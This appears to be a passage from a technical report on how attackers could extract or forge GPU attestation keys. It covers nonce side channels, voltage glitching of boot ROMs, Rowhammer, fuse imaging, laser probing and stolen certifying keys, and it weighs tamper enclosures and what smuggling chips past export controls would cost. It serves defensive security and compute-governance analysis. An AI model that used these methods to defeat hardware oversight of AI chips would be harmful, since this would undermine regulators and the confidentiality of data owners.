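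Infineon had tried to hide k with masking, which mixes a secret with a random number before the chip works on it. In the toy signature, the chip could choose a mask of 5 and invert 5 × 12 = 60 instead of 12, so someone watching the inversion would learn 60 but not 12. The inverse of 60 is 32. Multiplying 32 by the mask gives 160, and dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 59, the correct inverse of k.

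Infineon's mask was only 32 bits long, so it had about 4.3 billion possible values. Roche recovered the masked number from the radiation, and a computer then found k in seconds.

Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. The attacker has to open its plastic case to place the probe, but can leave the chip's package intact. Roche recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes, selected the six that were easiest to analyse and got the private key from five of them, an average of one success per 40 signatures recorded. The analysis took about 24 hours, mostly by hand, though Roche thinks software could do it in less than an hour.

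The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche used a further €30,000 oscilloscope on the YubiKey but believes the one in the basic setup would have been good enough. The expertise was harder to acquire. Roche worked on the project on and off for two years, practising on a smartcard with a similar chip and a known key.

Infineon responded by making the mask as long as k. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version in May 2024. Owners of older YubiKeys can't update them. The flaw also affects Infineon's TPMs. Since a TPM signs one of the six reports from each GB200 switch tray, a buyer should ask who made the TPM and whether its library has the fix.

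### Fewer signatures, better random numbers

A chip can also limit how often it signs. The table shows how long each attack would take to collect its signatures if the chip signed once a minute.

| Target | Attacker's access | Signatures needed | Time at one per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel firmware TPM | Software on the computer | About 1,300 | 22 hours |
| STMicroelectronics TPM | Software on the computer | Fewer than 40,000 | Up to 28 days |
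| Server using Intel's TPM | Another computer on the local network | 45,000 | 31 days |
| YubiKey 5Ci | Probe beside the chip | About 40 | 40 minutes |

A limit might help a cloud customer, because the operator would have to send a suspicious number of requests for weeks. It would do little against a smuggler, who can leave the equipment running, and would barely slow an attack like Roche's.

The GPU's device identity key should be harder to attack this way than its attestation key. If the GPU uses the identity key only to certify the attestation key at boot, an attacker gets about one signature per restart. But if the leak is as bad as Infineon's, the attacker would need only 40 restarts.

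It is hard to judge how well a radiation attack would work on a GPU. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, say that GPUs tend to emit stronger signals than CPUs because they use more power. That helps an attacker spy on the GPU's main calculations, but those calculations create noise when the target is the small security processor. An owner could avoid much of this noise by measuring while the GPU is starting up or idle.

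A weak random number generator may repeat values of k or produce predictable ones. The chip can avoid relying on the generator by computing k from the private key and the report's hash, which is called deterministic signing. Different reports then get different values of k, and nobody without the private key can predict them.

Deterministic signing uses the same k whenever the chip signs the same data, so an attacker can repeat the operation and average the measurements to remove noise. Causing faults may work even better. Suppose the toy chip computes k from the hash 60, and then a glitch changes the hash to 61 just before the final calculation. The chip produces s = 26 instead of 68, with the same r. Together with the correct signature, this gives the attacker two equations with the same k, which can be solved for the private key as before.

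Hedged signing also mixes fresh random bits into the calculation of k, so k changes every time unless the random number generator fails, in which case the method is still as good as deterministic signing. Hedged signing seems the better choice for a GPU whose owner may be hostile, since the owner can repeat challenges and disturb the chip. It doesn't replace constant-time code or masking, because a chip that leaks k will do so no matter how k was chosen.

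### Glitching AMD's Secure Processor

A processor works reliably only within a certain range of voltages. If the voltage drops for a tiny fraction of a second, the processor may calculate a wrong result or skip an instruction. An attacker can cause such a drop while the boot ROM checks the signature on the first firmware. If the fault lets hostile firmware through, the attacker controls the root of trust.

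Buhren and Krachenfels attacked the AMD Secure Processor on three generations of server CPU, Zen 1 to Zen 3, with equipment that cost about $42. They lowered the voltage while the boot ROM was checking a public key, which sometimes made the ROM accept their key instead of AMD's. Nearly every attempt failed, but the equipment could make more than 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision. After several hours of tuning, the average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

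The researchers could then run their own code and extract the secrets behind the CPU's attestation keys. An attacker who has these secrets can sign false attestation reports on any computer, without further access to the CPU. As proof, the researchers published signatures of their paper's title that anyone can check with AMD's public keys.

AMD's version-dependent keys didn't prevent this. The chip makes the secret for an older firmware version by hashing the secret for a newer one. Firmware can compute the keys of older versions but not newer ones, because it can't reverse the hash. But the researchers used the glitch to obtain the seeds from which the chip computes the keys for every version, including future ones. A DICE chip would have the same problem if an attacker took over its boot ROM. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to give the researchers an official statement.

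### Glitching NVIDIA's Tegra X2

NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a processor for cars and other embedded devices, had a similar weakness. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) found that its boot ROM contained a hidden program for loading test code. NVIDIA used fuses to disable this program in finished products. A voltage drop while the chip was checking the fuses could make it start the program anyway, which would then run any code without checking for a signature.

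The attack first succeeded after about eight hours. Once the researchers knew the right timing, they could repeat it in under ten seconds, usually in under two. They copied the whole boot ROM and the keys the chip uses to decrypt its firmware. These were not attestation keys, but the attack shows how a leftover factory function can expose secrets in a finished chip.

NVIDIA reproduced the attack and confirmed that it affected the X2 and earlier Tegra chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For existing products, it suggested covering the circuit board with tough resin or metal shielding. But Bittner and colleagues point out that someone attacking only one device could move the chip to a different board.

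Both attacks weaken the argument that extracting keys from thousands of chips is too expensive, because that argument assumes an attacker must open and probe each chip. At 46.5 minutes per chip, the smuggler with 2,400 chips could glitch them all in about 78 days with one set of equipment, or about eight days with ten sets. Preparing each circuit board would add time, and a newer GPU might resist the attack. But if a GPU were as vulnerable as the chips in these attacks, the number of keys needed would not be much of an obstacle.

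### How a chip can resist faults

The simplest defence is to repeat important checks. Suppose a glitch has a one in 1,000 chance of defeating a check. At 1,100 attempts an hour, an attacker would succeed in just under an hour on average. If the chip checked twice and the attacker had to defeat each check separately, the chance of defeating both would fall to one in a million, and the average wait would rise to 38 days.

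Random delays make it harder for an attacker to time a disturbance correctly. If each check could happen at any of 100 equally likely times, the chance of defeating both checks would fall to one in ten billion, and an attacker would need more than 1,000 years on average to succeed. Real chips are less secure than this calculation suggests, because one disturbance may affect both checks and the chip's power use may reveal when each one is happening.

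Programmers can also represent "valid" and "invalid" with numbers that differ in many bits, so that flipping one bit doesn't turn a refusal into an approval. A chip can check its own signature before releasing it, which stops many attacks that rely on a faulty signature.

A glitch detector resets the chip when it detects abnormal voltage. NVIDIA has patented a detector in which circuits on one power supply monitor another, so that a single disturbance is less likely to stop the detector from working. Bittner and colleagues consider this promising but warn that some glitches may still escape detection. They recommend defences in both hardware and software.

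Designers must add these defences before manufacture, and they don't always do so. Bittner and colleagues found most of the software defences in leaked boot code for an updated version of the Tegra X1, but the Tegra X2 lacked them.

Once an attacker controls the firmware, the most useful protection is hardware that never releases the key to code. In the AMD attack, the boot ROM passed the secret behind one of the attestation keys to the firmware in a readable buffer, and the researchers copied it. Another key, used for decrypting firmware, stayed in memory that code couldn't read, so the researchers could make the chip decrypt data with it but couldn't read the key directly.

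Even with this protection, the cryptographic engine would need masking and constant-time operation, because a key that code can't read may still leak through electromagnetic radiation.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design that stores no secret. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits that stop it working unless they receive a signed licence. The circuits would need only a public key to check the licence, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them to use the chip. Attestation can't work this way because the GPU has to sign challenges with its own private key, and a single successful attack on that key is enough to forge its signatures.

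### What proofs and certificates establish

Formal verification could prove, for example, that no instruction lets firmware read the identity key, or that signing takes the same number of clock cycles for every k. The second proof would have ruled out the timing leaks in the TPMs.

A proof covers only the properties someone thought to state, and it assumes a model of how the circuit behaves. A voltage glitch makes the real circuit behave differently from that model. A proof that firmware can't read a key doesn't rule out a probe picking it up.

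For certification, an outside laboratory tests a particular version of a product. The H100 reportedly passed FIPS 140-3 at Level 2, which requires physical tampering to leave visible signs. Only Level 4, the highest, requires protection against fault injection. The certificate is therefore good evidence that the H100's cryptography gives correct results, but weak evidence that the H100 would withstand a glitching attack.

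Common Criteria, an international scheme, tests a product against a document that sets out its security claims. Its highest level of vulnerability testing covers skilled attackers with physical access, so it is more relevant to the threat from a hostile owner. But Infineon's flaw went undetected through about 80 evaluations at the top two levels over 14 years. The same laboratory carried out all of them, so they provided fewer independent checks than their number suggests.

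Similarly, the TPMs in the 2019 study included devices certified under Common Criteria and the previous version of FIPS 140. The Common Criteria requirements specifically covered timing leaks.

Certification still has value. Roche recommends using an affected security chip over a product without one, since the attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill. But a buyer should ask which attacks the laboratory tried and on which version. A corrected version may also not be certified yet. When *EUCLEAK* appeared in September 2024, Roche knew of no certification for Infineon's corrected library.

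### Attacks on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

None of the keys in these cases came from a Hopper, Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU. The attacks show what GPU designers need to defend against, but they don't establish whether a particular GPU is vulnerable. The AMD and Tegra results are from 2021, and NVIDIA has had time to add defences since.

The 2026 study by Gu and colleagues is more relevant because it examined a working H100. They found that the server's operator could see some information about commands and memory transfers, but nothing they found exposed the identity key. They concentrated on data passing between the CPU and GPU and didn't try to glitch the GPU or measure its radiation, so their study provides little evidence of how well it resists those attacks.

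### Why Rowhammer does not reach a fused key

Rowhammer, another group of recent attacks, can look like a threat to the identity key. A GPU's main memory stores bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. A program that accesses certain rows very rapidly can make charge leak from the rows next to them, flipping some of their bits. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the GPU.

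*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000 workstation card. In April 2026, two more teams used Rowhammer to take control of the whole computer, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Their attacks worked only if the computer's IOMMU, which restricts the system memory a device can access, was switched off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) then demonstrated the same takeover with the IOMMU on.

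These attacks target page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. A program that flips the right bit can gain access to its own page table and then read or change any of the GPU's memory. In the GPUBreach attack, Lin and colleagues stole secret keys from another user's program this way.

NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as a defence. It repairs a single wrong bit in a small block of data and detects two, but can miss three. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more effective way to flip bits. On the A6000, it produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with 16 in the original attack. With error correction on, the attacker could still take control. After detecting an error it couldn't repair, the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds, long enough for the attacker's program to use the altered data.

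The stolen keys in GPUBreach belonged to a cryptographic library that keeps them in the GPU's main memory. A fused identity key is different. It is stored in the chip itself, and a well-designed chip copies it only into registers inside a security processor or cryptographic engine. Rowhammer doesn't flip bits in fuses, and control of the page tables doesn't give a program access to those registers. (Main memory is a risky place for attestation keys on CPUs too: the TEE.fail attack of 2025 obtained some by recording memory traffic.)

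The demonstrations also used workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 uses HBM. Lin and colleagues knew of no Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM when they wrote *GPUBreach*, published in May 2026. However, they note that NVIDIA's security notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

The attestation key may be more exposed than the identity key. If an attacker could alter the GSP's resource manager firmware in GPU memory after the GPU had checked it, the GPU might keep reporting the original measurements. If the GSP also kept the attestation key in GPU memory, the attacker might be able to read it. NVIDIA may have blocked both attacks with hardware protection or by keeping the key elsewhere, but an outsider can't rule them out without knowing where the key is stored.

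## Reading keys out of silicon, and tamper protection

An attacker who owns the chip can also look for the key directly. A laboratory can open the package, strip away the wiring and examine the circuits with instruments that chip makers use to diagnose faulty chips. The instruments are expensive, but some laboratories rent them out by the hour. For many attackers, the bigger obstacle is that the chip may not work afterwards.

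### What a laboratory can do

| Method | What the attacker gets | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging the fuses | The stored bits | No, because the wiring above the fuses has to come off |
| Touching wires with tiny needles | The values passing along those wires | Sometimes, if the attacker can reach the wires without breaking others |
| Editing circuits with an ion beam | A changed connection, such as one that keeps a debug port closed | Sometimes, but a misplaced cut can ruin the chip |
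| Scanning running transistors with a laser | The values that the chip is holding at that moment | Usually, since the chip has to keep running during the scan |

A focused ion beam is a narrow stream of charged atoms, usually gallium. It produces an image of the chip's surface at low current and can cut wires or deposit new ones at higher current.

Once the layers above are removed, an electron microscope clearly shows which ordinary fuses have blown. It can't show the hole in a blown antifuse, because the insulating layer may be just a nanometre thick. A more powerful type of electron microscope can, but the laboratory has to cut a separate slice of the chip for each bit or short run of bits. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) reports a commercial quote of just over $3,000 per slice and estimates that reading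 a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. Synopsys, which designs antifuse memory, advertised the memory's contents as "virtually impossible to detect".

### Reading the RP2350's antifuses

The same team, from the security firm IOActive, found a much cheaper method. They tested it on the RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi processor that can store the key for decrypting its firmware in Synopsys antifuses.

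1. The attacker opens the package and removes the wiring above the antifuses, leaving the metal contacts that touch the silicon.
2. An ion beam scans the contacts at very low current and leaves a little positive charge on each.
3. At a blown antifuse, the charge drains away through the hole in the insulation. At an intact one, it stays.
4. The charged contacts pull back the electrons that form the image, so they look dark. Bright contacts are 1s and dark contacts are 0s.

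Each contact serves two antifuses in different rows, and the image shows only whether at least one of them has blown. This is enough to read a key if the paired row is blank. If the paired row contains unrelated random bits, about a quarter of the contacts will look dark, which means that both bits are 0. The other contacts leave about 192 bits of a 256-bit key uncertain, far too many to guess. A designer could go further and store the opposite of each key bit in the paired row, which would make every contact look bright. But the researchers have identified several possible ways to read the two rows separately, so this defence may not work for long.

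In the white paper *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on blank chips, then one to two days for each target. An ion-beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may charge about $200 an hour to use one, or two to three times that with a trained operator. Four hours with an operator would therefore cost $1,600 to $2,400. The process destroys the chip and has a small chance of damaging it before the key is read, so an attacker would probably buy several chips.

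### Reading a running chip with a laser

No matter how a chip stores its key, it has to load the key into ordinary memory cells or registers before using it. In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) used a laser to look for keys there. Infrared light passes through silicon, so a laser can reach the transistors from the back of the chip, where no wiring is in the way.

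An attacker can use either of two techniques to read a key from a chip's memory cells. In the first, the attacker warms a spot on the chip with a laser while measuring the current the chip draws. Warming certain transistors raises the current slightly, and which transistors have this effect depends on whether the memory cell holds a 0 or a 1. In the second, the attacker makes the supply voltage vary at a known frequency, and the light reflected from transistors that are switched on varies in brightness at the same frequency. Both techniques need the key to stay in place during the scan, so the attacker may have to stop the chip's clock. Some cryptographic circuits make the attack easier by leaving a key in their registers after using it.

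An attacker would normally have to work out which of the many transistors hold the key, but Krachenfels and colleagues had neural networks do this. They loaded random keys into a chip, scanned it after each one, and trained the networks to predict the key bits from the images. The costs below are for renting the equipment with an operator at $300 an hour.

| Target | Manufacturing process | Key bits | Time per image | Rental cost |
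|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed key memory in a Xilinx reconfigurable chip | 20 nm | 256 | 2 minutes | $509 |
| Main memory of a Texas Instruments microcontroller | 180 nm | 512 | 13 minutes | $6,500, or $52,000 with random data in the rest of the memory |
| Registers in an Intel reconfigurable chip | 60 nm | 16 | Under 3 minutes | $667 |

Buying the equipment for both techniques would cost about $1 million, or about $100,000 for the heating technique alone.

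Masking, the defence that mixes a key with random bits, did not help much. The researchers simulated it by treating the XOR of two stored bits as one key bit. The networks learned to combine the two bits correctly in every case tried on the Xilinx memory, but only for some pairs on the microcontroller.

The researchers tested their networks only on further images of the chip they had trained on, not on a separate victim's chip. They also acknowledge that the method can't extract a key from one-time-programmable memory, because the attacker can't load known keys for training.

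### How much of this applies to a GPU

Neither team attacked a GPU. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that ion beams and laser microscopes could extract GPU keys, but the laser study they cite is the one by Krachenfels and colleagues. The evidence from smaller chips makes extraction from a GPU plausible, but it is a much weaker guide to what extraction would cost or how many GPUs would survive.

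A method for imaging the fuses would probably take longer to develop for an H100 than for the RP2350. The RP2350 measures about 5.5 square millimetres and uses an old 40 nm process. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its main chip sits face down beside stacks of memory on a shared base. An attacker would have to detach the chip, find the fuses and remove more layers of wiring than the RP2350 has, all without damaging the fuses. If NVIDIA encrypts the fused key, the attacker would also need the decryption key. None of these difficulties rules the method out, and Zonenberg and colleagues expect similar techniques to work on other chips with antifuses.

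Editing the circuits should be harder. Petrie notes that AI chips made on processes below 7 nm have features too fine for most common ion-beam editing tools to resolve. The fuses are less protected by this because they can be much larger than the transistors around them. An antifuse cell in the RP2350 is about 570 by 440 nm, more than ten times the nominal size of the chip's process in each direction.

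A GPU's face-down mounting makes a laser attack easier, because removing the cooler exposes the back of the chip. The Xilinx chip in the laser study needed no further preparation. The main difficulty is resolution. The researchers' laser spot was about 1,000 nm wide, and even the smallest memory cells they read measured 2,500 by 1,900 nm. A special lens can improve the resolution to about 200 nm, but a GPU's registers may still be small enough for several to fall under one spot. Krachenfels and colleagues think software might separate the overlapping signals, but had not tried it. The attacker would also have to keep the GPU cool while its back is exposed.

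The training method wouldn't work directly on a GPU's identity key, because NVIDIA chose the key at the factory or the chip generated it there. An attacker would have to find the right registers by more traditional reverse engineering, but only once per GPU model, since all GPUs of a model have the same layout.

### What NVIDIA leaves out

NVIDIA's threat model excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't define the term, but ion beams and laser microscopes are far more advanced than the data-line recorders that the model covers. Their white paper describes no sensors to detect someone opening the package, and no way to erase the identity key if that happens. The GPU destroys the encryption keys for a customer's session when it resets, but the identity key stays in the fuses.

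Ansari describes the H100's fused keys, secure boot and attestation, drawing on a report by the research organisation RAND, and judges that such commercial features still fall well short of attestation that could withstand a state with physical access, though the gap is narrowing. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) similarly consider today's confidential computing probably insecure against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted access to the hardware. They think it may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to attack its own chips.

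### Meshes, batteries and enclosures

Most proposals for stronger protection put the chip in an enclosure that detects intrusion. Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design puts each AI chip in such an enclosure, alongside a small processor that checks how the chip is used. The enclosure could also protect an attestation key.

A common detector is a mesh, a long conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody drills through or cuts the mesh. Another design sends radio waves through the inside of the enclosure and detects changes in their reflections, although its developers tested their prototype only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect laser light, radiation, abnormal voltage and sudden changes in temperature. Petrie and Aarne suggest using several independent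 sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one part.

Tamper sensors need power, so an attacker can disable them by unplugging the GPU. If the key is in plain fuses, the attacker can then open the enclosure unnoticed and image the fuses. A battery keeps the sensors on. It can also power the memory that holds the key, so that the sensors can quickly erase the key by cutting that power. Battery-backed memory isn't enough by itself. The Xilinx key memory in the laser study was of this type, and the researchers read it with the chip's main power off because nothing detected the laser.

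The battery also has to last through shipping and storage. If it ran out, the chip would lose its identity even though nobody had attacked it, and the maker would have to decide how to issue a new identity without letting thieves get one the same way.

An enclosure can instead act as a PUF. At each start, the chip measures small electrical irregularities in the enclosure's mesh, derives a key from them and uses it to decrypt the identity key. Drilling a hole in the enclosure changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer derive the right key. This protects the chip even when it has no power, without needing a battery. An SRAM PUF inside the chip doesn't protect the rest of the hardware this way, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

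A PUF enclosure has two weaknesses while the chip is running: the derived key is in registers, where a laser could in principle read it, and measuring the mesh again may take seconds. Active sensors can react in about a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that the circuit derive the key at start-up, then switch to continuous monitoring and delete the key and any decrypted data if it detects tampering.

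An opaque coating on the back surface of the chip itself can also block the laser, and circuits can check whether the coating is intact. Krachenfels and colleagues describe this design, but in 2021 they knew of no version ready for mass production.

Secure enclosures already exist for the small cryptographic devices that banks and certificate issuers use. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these products, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device, which an export regulator would most want to know.

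Giving each chip its own key limits the damage from one successful extraction, but an attacker can develop a method on a few chips and use it on the rest. Varying the hardware would make the attacker repeat the research. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several designs at once and fixing known weaknesses in each new generation, so that an attacker has to start again every two or three years.

### Evidence or automatic response

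Breaking into a tamper-evident enclosure leaves damage that an inspector can see, but the enclosure does nothing to stop the intruder. A tamper-responsive enclosure automatically erases keys or disables the chip when it detects an intrusion.

The 2024 version of the flexHEG proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), combined the two strongest responses. An intrusion would wipe every secret and permanently disable the AI chip, for instance by blowing many of its fuses. In the 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking what chips have done, because an owner couldn't tamper with many of them unnoticed. They reserve automatic disablement for rules about future use, which an owner could otherwise break openly by removing the controls.

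Suppose inspectors examine 300 of a country's 10,000 GPUs at random. If the country has opened 100 of them, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has opened only one, the chance is 3%. Tamper evidence therefore works much better against a state that needs to tamper with many chips than against an attacker who needs one key. It also requires good seals. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals have apparently been defeated, and they suggest combining seals with cameras, which most data centres already have.

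O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers by how much they want to avoid being caught. A state that wants to stay in a treaty may spend heavily on an attack but still want to hide it, so the risk of inspection can deter that state. A smuggler whose chips have already left the country has no inspection to fear. Evidence of tampering also does little to help a hospital, because its patient records could be stolen months before anyone checks the seal.

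Erasing the key may be enough for an export regulator. A smuggler who wants to use GPUs in China while a computer in Malaysia answers their attestation challenges needs a copy of each key. If opening a GPU erases its key, the computer can't answer. The GPU may still run AI models, but it will miss its next challenge, and the regulator will know to investigate. Permanently disabling the chip would also deny the smuggler its computing power, but it would make false alarms much more serious.

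Disabling a chip reliably is also difficult. Proposals include a high-voltage pulse from a capacitor, antifuses spread throughout the chip, and a thin layer of reactive material that burns the circuits. A less destructive option is to encrypt the firmware a chip needs to run, using a key that tampering destroys. But Petrie and Aarne point out that one employee at the maker could leak the unencrypted firmware, making every disabled chip usable again.

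### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A GPU is harder to enclose than a bank's cryptographic device because it gives off much more heat, up to 1,200 watts for a B200. If the enclosure puts a layer between the chip and its cooler, a thermal resistance of just 0.01°C per watt would make the chip 12°C hotter. The cooler could go inside the enclosure too, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a probe. A liquid-cooled design could keep its own coolant in a closed loop and transfer the heat at the wall.

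Smaller enclosures need to be opened less often for repairs. If, for illustration, each GPU had a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, an enclosure with eight GPUs would have a 34% chance of needing to be opened that year, and one with 72 GPUs a 97% chance. The designer could include spare GPUs and leave broken ones in place, but that works better in some network layouts than in others. Larger enclosures are easier to add to existing servers, though, because they needn't fit closely around a particular chip.

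Even if each GPU raised a false tamper alarm only once every 1,000 years, a company with 100,000 GPUs would get about two a week. If each alarm permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, the company would lose $3 million a year. If the alarm only erased a key, the company could keep using the chip for work that needs no attestation, and the maker might be able to restore the chip's identity after an inspection.

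Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that owners would accept a cost increase of 1–2% for tamper protection in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulators required it, and 20% with strong political support. They also estimate that protection built into new AI chips would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from when a maker starts work to displace unprotected chips from the most advanced AI development. Enclosures for GPUs already in use would be quicker, but their owners would have to agree to install them.

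### What an extraction costs

A smuggler needs to extract a key from every GPU and leave each GPU working. The smuggler can use the key to answer attestation challenges in the GPU's place, but this is useful only if the real chip can still do valuable work elsewhere.

The average added cost of each usable chip is:

F/N + (c + pV)/(1 − p)

- F is the cost of developing the method.
- N is the number of usable chips that the smuggler wants.
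- c is the cost of each attempt.
- p is the chance that an attempt destroys the chip.
- V is the value of a chip.

The formula assumes that every attempt either destroys the chip or extracts its key without damaging it. Dividing by 1 − p accounts for failed attempts. If p is 0.2, the smuggler needs an average of 1.25 attempts per success.

No public figures exist for a GPU, so the following numbers are illustrative. Let F be $10 million, N 1,000, c $2,000 and V $30,000. With p = 0.2, the smuggler has to attack 1,250 chips and destroys 250:

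1. Development costs $10 million.
2. The 1,250 attempts cost $2.5 million.
3. The 250 destroyed chips are worth $7.5 million.

The total is $20 million, or $20,000 per usable chip. If p = 0.9, the smuggler has to attack 10,000 chips and destroys 9,000 of them, and the added cost rises to $300,000 per usable chip.

| Usable chips wanted | Added cost each if p = 0.2 | Added cost each if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
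| 100 | $110,000 | $390,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| 2,400 | About $14,000 | About $294,000 |

Buying more chips spreads the development cost but doesn't reduce the cost of destroying them. If the smuggler were willing to add $30,000 to the price of each of 1,000 chips, the attack would stop being worthwhile once p exceeded 0.36, so a tamper response could deter it without working every time. The destroyed chips would also stop answering challenges, and a regulator should notice if that happened to a fifth of a company's GPUs within a few months.

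The calculation depends heavily on p and c, and attackers will try to lower both. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper. A reliable laser method could make p very small. If p fell to 0.01 and the other figures stayed the same, the added cost across 1,000 chips would be about $12,300 per chip, mostly for development.

An attacker who wants to fake a confidential GPU may need only one key and doesn't need the original GPU to survive, so they can use destructive methods such as fuse imaging. If half of all attempts yielded a key, the attacker would need two GPUs on average, costing $64,000 including the laboratory work. Even with the full $10 million for development added, a state might consider this a good price for access to several companies' unreleased AI models.

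Making the chip more fragile would greatly raise the smuggler's costs but would barely affect the attacker targeting the hospital. To protect the hospital, the enclosure has to erase the key before anyone can read it.

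## Forgery through the maker's keys, and revocation

An enclosure that erases its key protects only the GPU inside it. A verifier trusts a GPU's signature because NVIDIA has certified the GPU's signing key, so someone who steals one of NVIDIA's certifying keys can use an ordinary computer to forge attestations for a GPU that doesn't exist. The thief generates a key pair, signs a certificate for it with the stolen key, and uses the new private key to sign a report containing any measurements they choose. The report passes all the verifier's checks, even if real GPUs keep their own keys secure.

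### What each stolen key would allow

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What it affects | How NVIDIA could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Certify fake GPUs of any model | Every verifier that trusts the root | Get a new root certificate to every verifier |
| Model | Certify fake GPUs of one model | All GPUs of that model | Revoke the key and certify the provisioners again with a new one |
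| Provisioner | Certify fake GPUs that seem to come from the factory | All GPUs that the key certified | Revoke the key and issue new certificates for the genuine GPUs |
| Firmware signing | Make genuine GPUs run hostile firmware | All GPUs that accept the key | Sign with a new key and make GPUs refuse the old one |
| Reference-value signing | Make verifiers accept bad measurements | All verifiers checking that product | Revoke the signer's certificate and sign the files again |

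A compromise of the root key would be the worst case. Palo Alto Networks' *Certificate Revocation Status Monitoring* warns that root certificates cannot be revoked. No higher key exists to sign the revocation, so every verifier has to delete its own copy of the root certificate, and any that doesn't will go on accepting forgeries. Restoring trust in genuine GPUs would be easier. The root signs only the model certificate, which comes with the driver, so NVIDIA could sign the same model key with a new root without changing the chips.

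A stolen provisioner key would cause more trouble for owners, because revoking it would also invalidate the certificates it had signed for genuine GPUs. NVIDIA would need a reliable factory record of those GPUs' public keys to tell them from keys the thief had certified. It could then publish new certificates for the genuine GPUs through its Device Identity Service without recalling any hardware.

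Using several issuing keys limits the damage if one is compromised. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists one root, one intermediate and four lower issuers (01, 02, 10 and 17) for the switch trays in Vera Rubin racks. If 20 issuers shared a million devices equally, one compromised key would mean replacing 50,000 certificates instead of a million.

A thief with NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could sign hostile firmware, but if the GPU follows DICE, its attestation certificate will contain that firmware's hash, which the verifier will reject. A thief who also had the reference-value key could add the hash to the approved list, and the GPU would then pass verification while accurately reporting the hostile firmware. NVIDIA should therefore keep the two keys on separate machines controlled by different people.

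Chips also have to stop accepting a stolen firmware key. Caliptra has fuses that can disable individual signing keys, but a hostile owner can decline to burn them.

NVIDIA uses a separate certificate chain for its network cards' reference files, with a root, an issuer for each product and a signer. This should stop someone who steals one product's key from approving firmware for another. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows that the signer's certificate for the ConnectX-7 card is valid for 15 years, until the end of 2039, which is a long time to keep a key safe.

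The server that reports revocations also has a signing key, and a thief could use it to report a revoked certificate as "good". NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a sample certificate for such a key, covering H100 reference files and valid for three years. The certificate carries a flag that exempts it from revocation checks. This prevents an endless loop of checks, but it could let a stolen key work until the certificate expires.

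### What past thefts and forgeries allowed

In early 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked two of the certificates the company used to sign Windows software, along with their private keys. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) reports that at least two programs that carried NVIDIA's signature, but that NVIDIA hadn't written, soon appeared in a malware database. The certificate used to sign them had expired in 2014. Windows still accepted drivers signed with it, because Microsoft had made an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015 so that old devices would keep working.

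Administrators could block the certificate, but Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* describes this as an advanced procedure. A general block could also have stopped genuine old drivers from loading. The theft did not let anyone forge a GPU's attestation report, because GPU verifiers require a different certificate chain. No public evidence suggests that the thieves obtained keys from that chain.

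A flaw in AMD's microcode let researchers forge the company's approval without stealing its private key. Microcode is a set of instructions inside a CPU that the maker can patch. Each patch for AMD's Zen CPUs carries a public key, and the CPU compares the key's hash with a stored value before using the key to check the patch's signature. NVIDIA's FSP needs a similar check.

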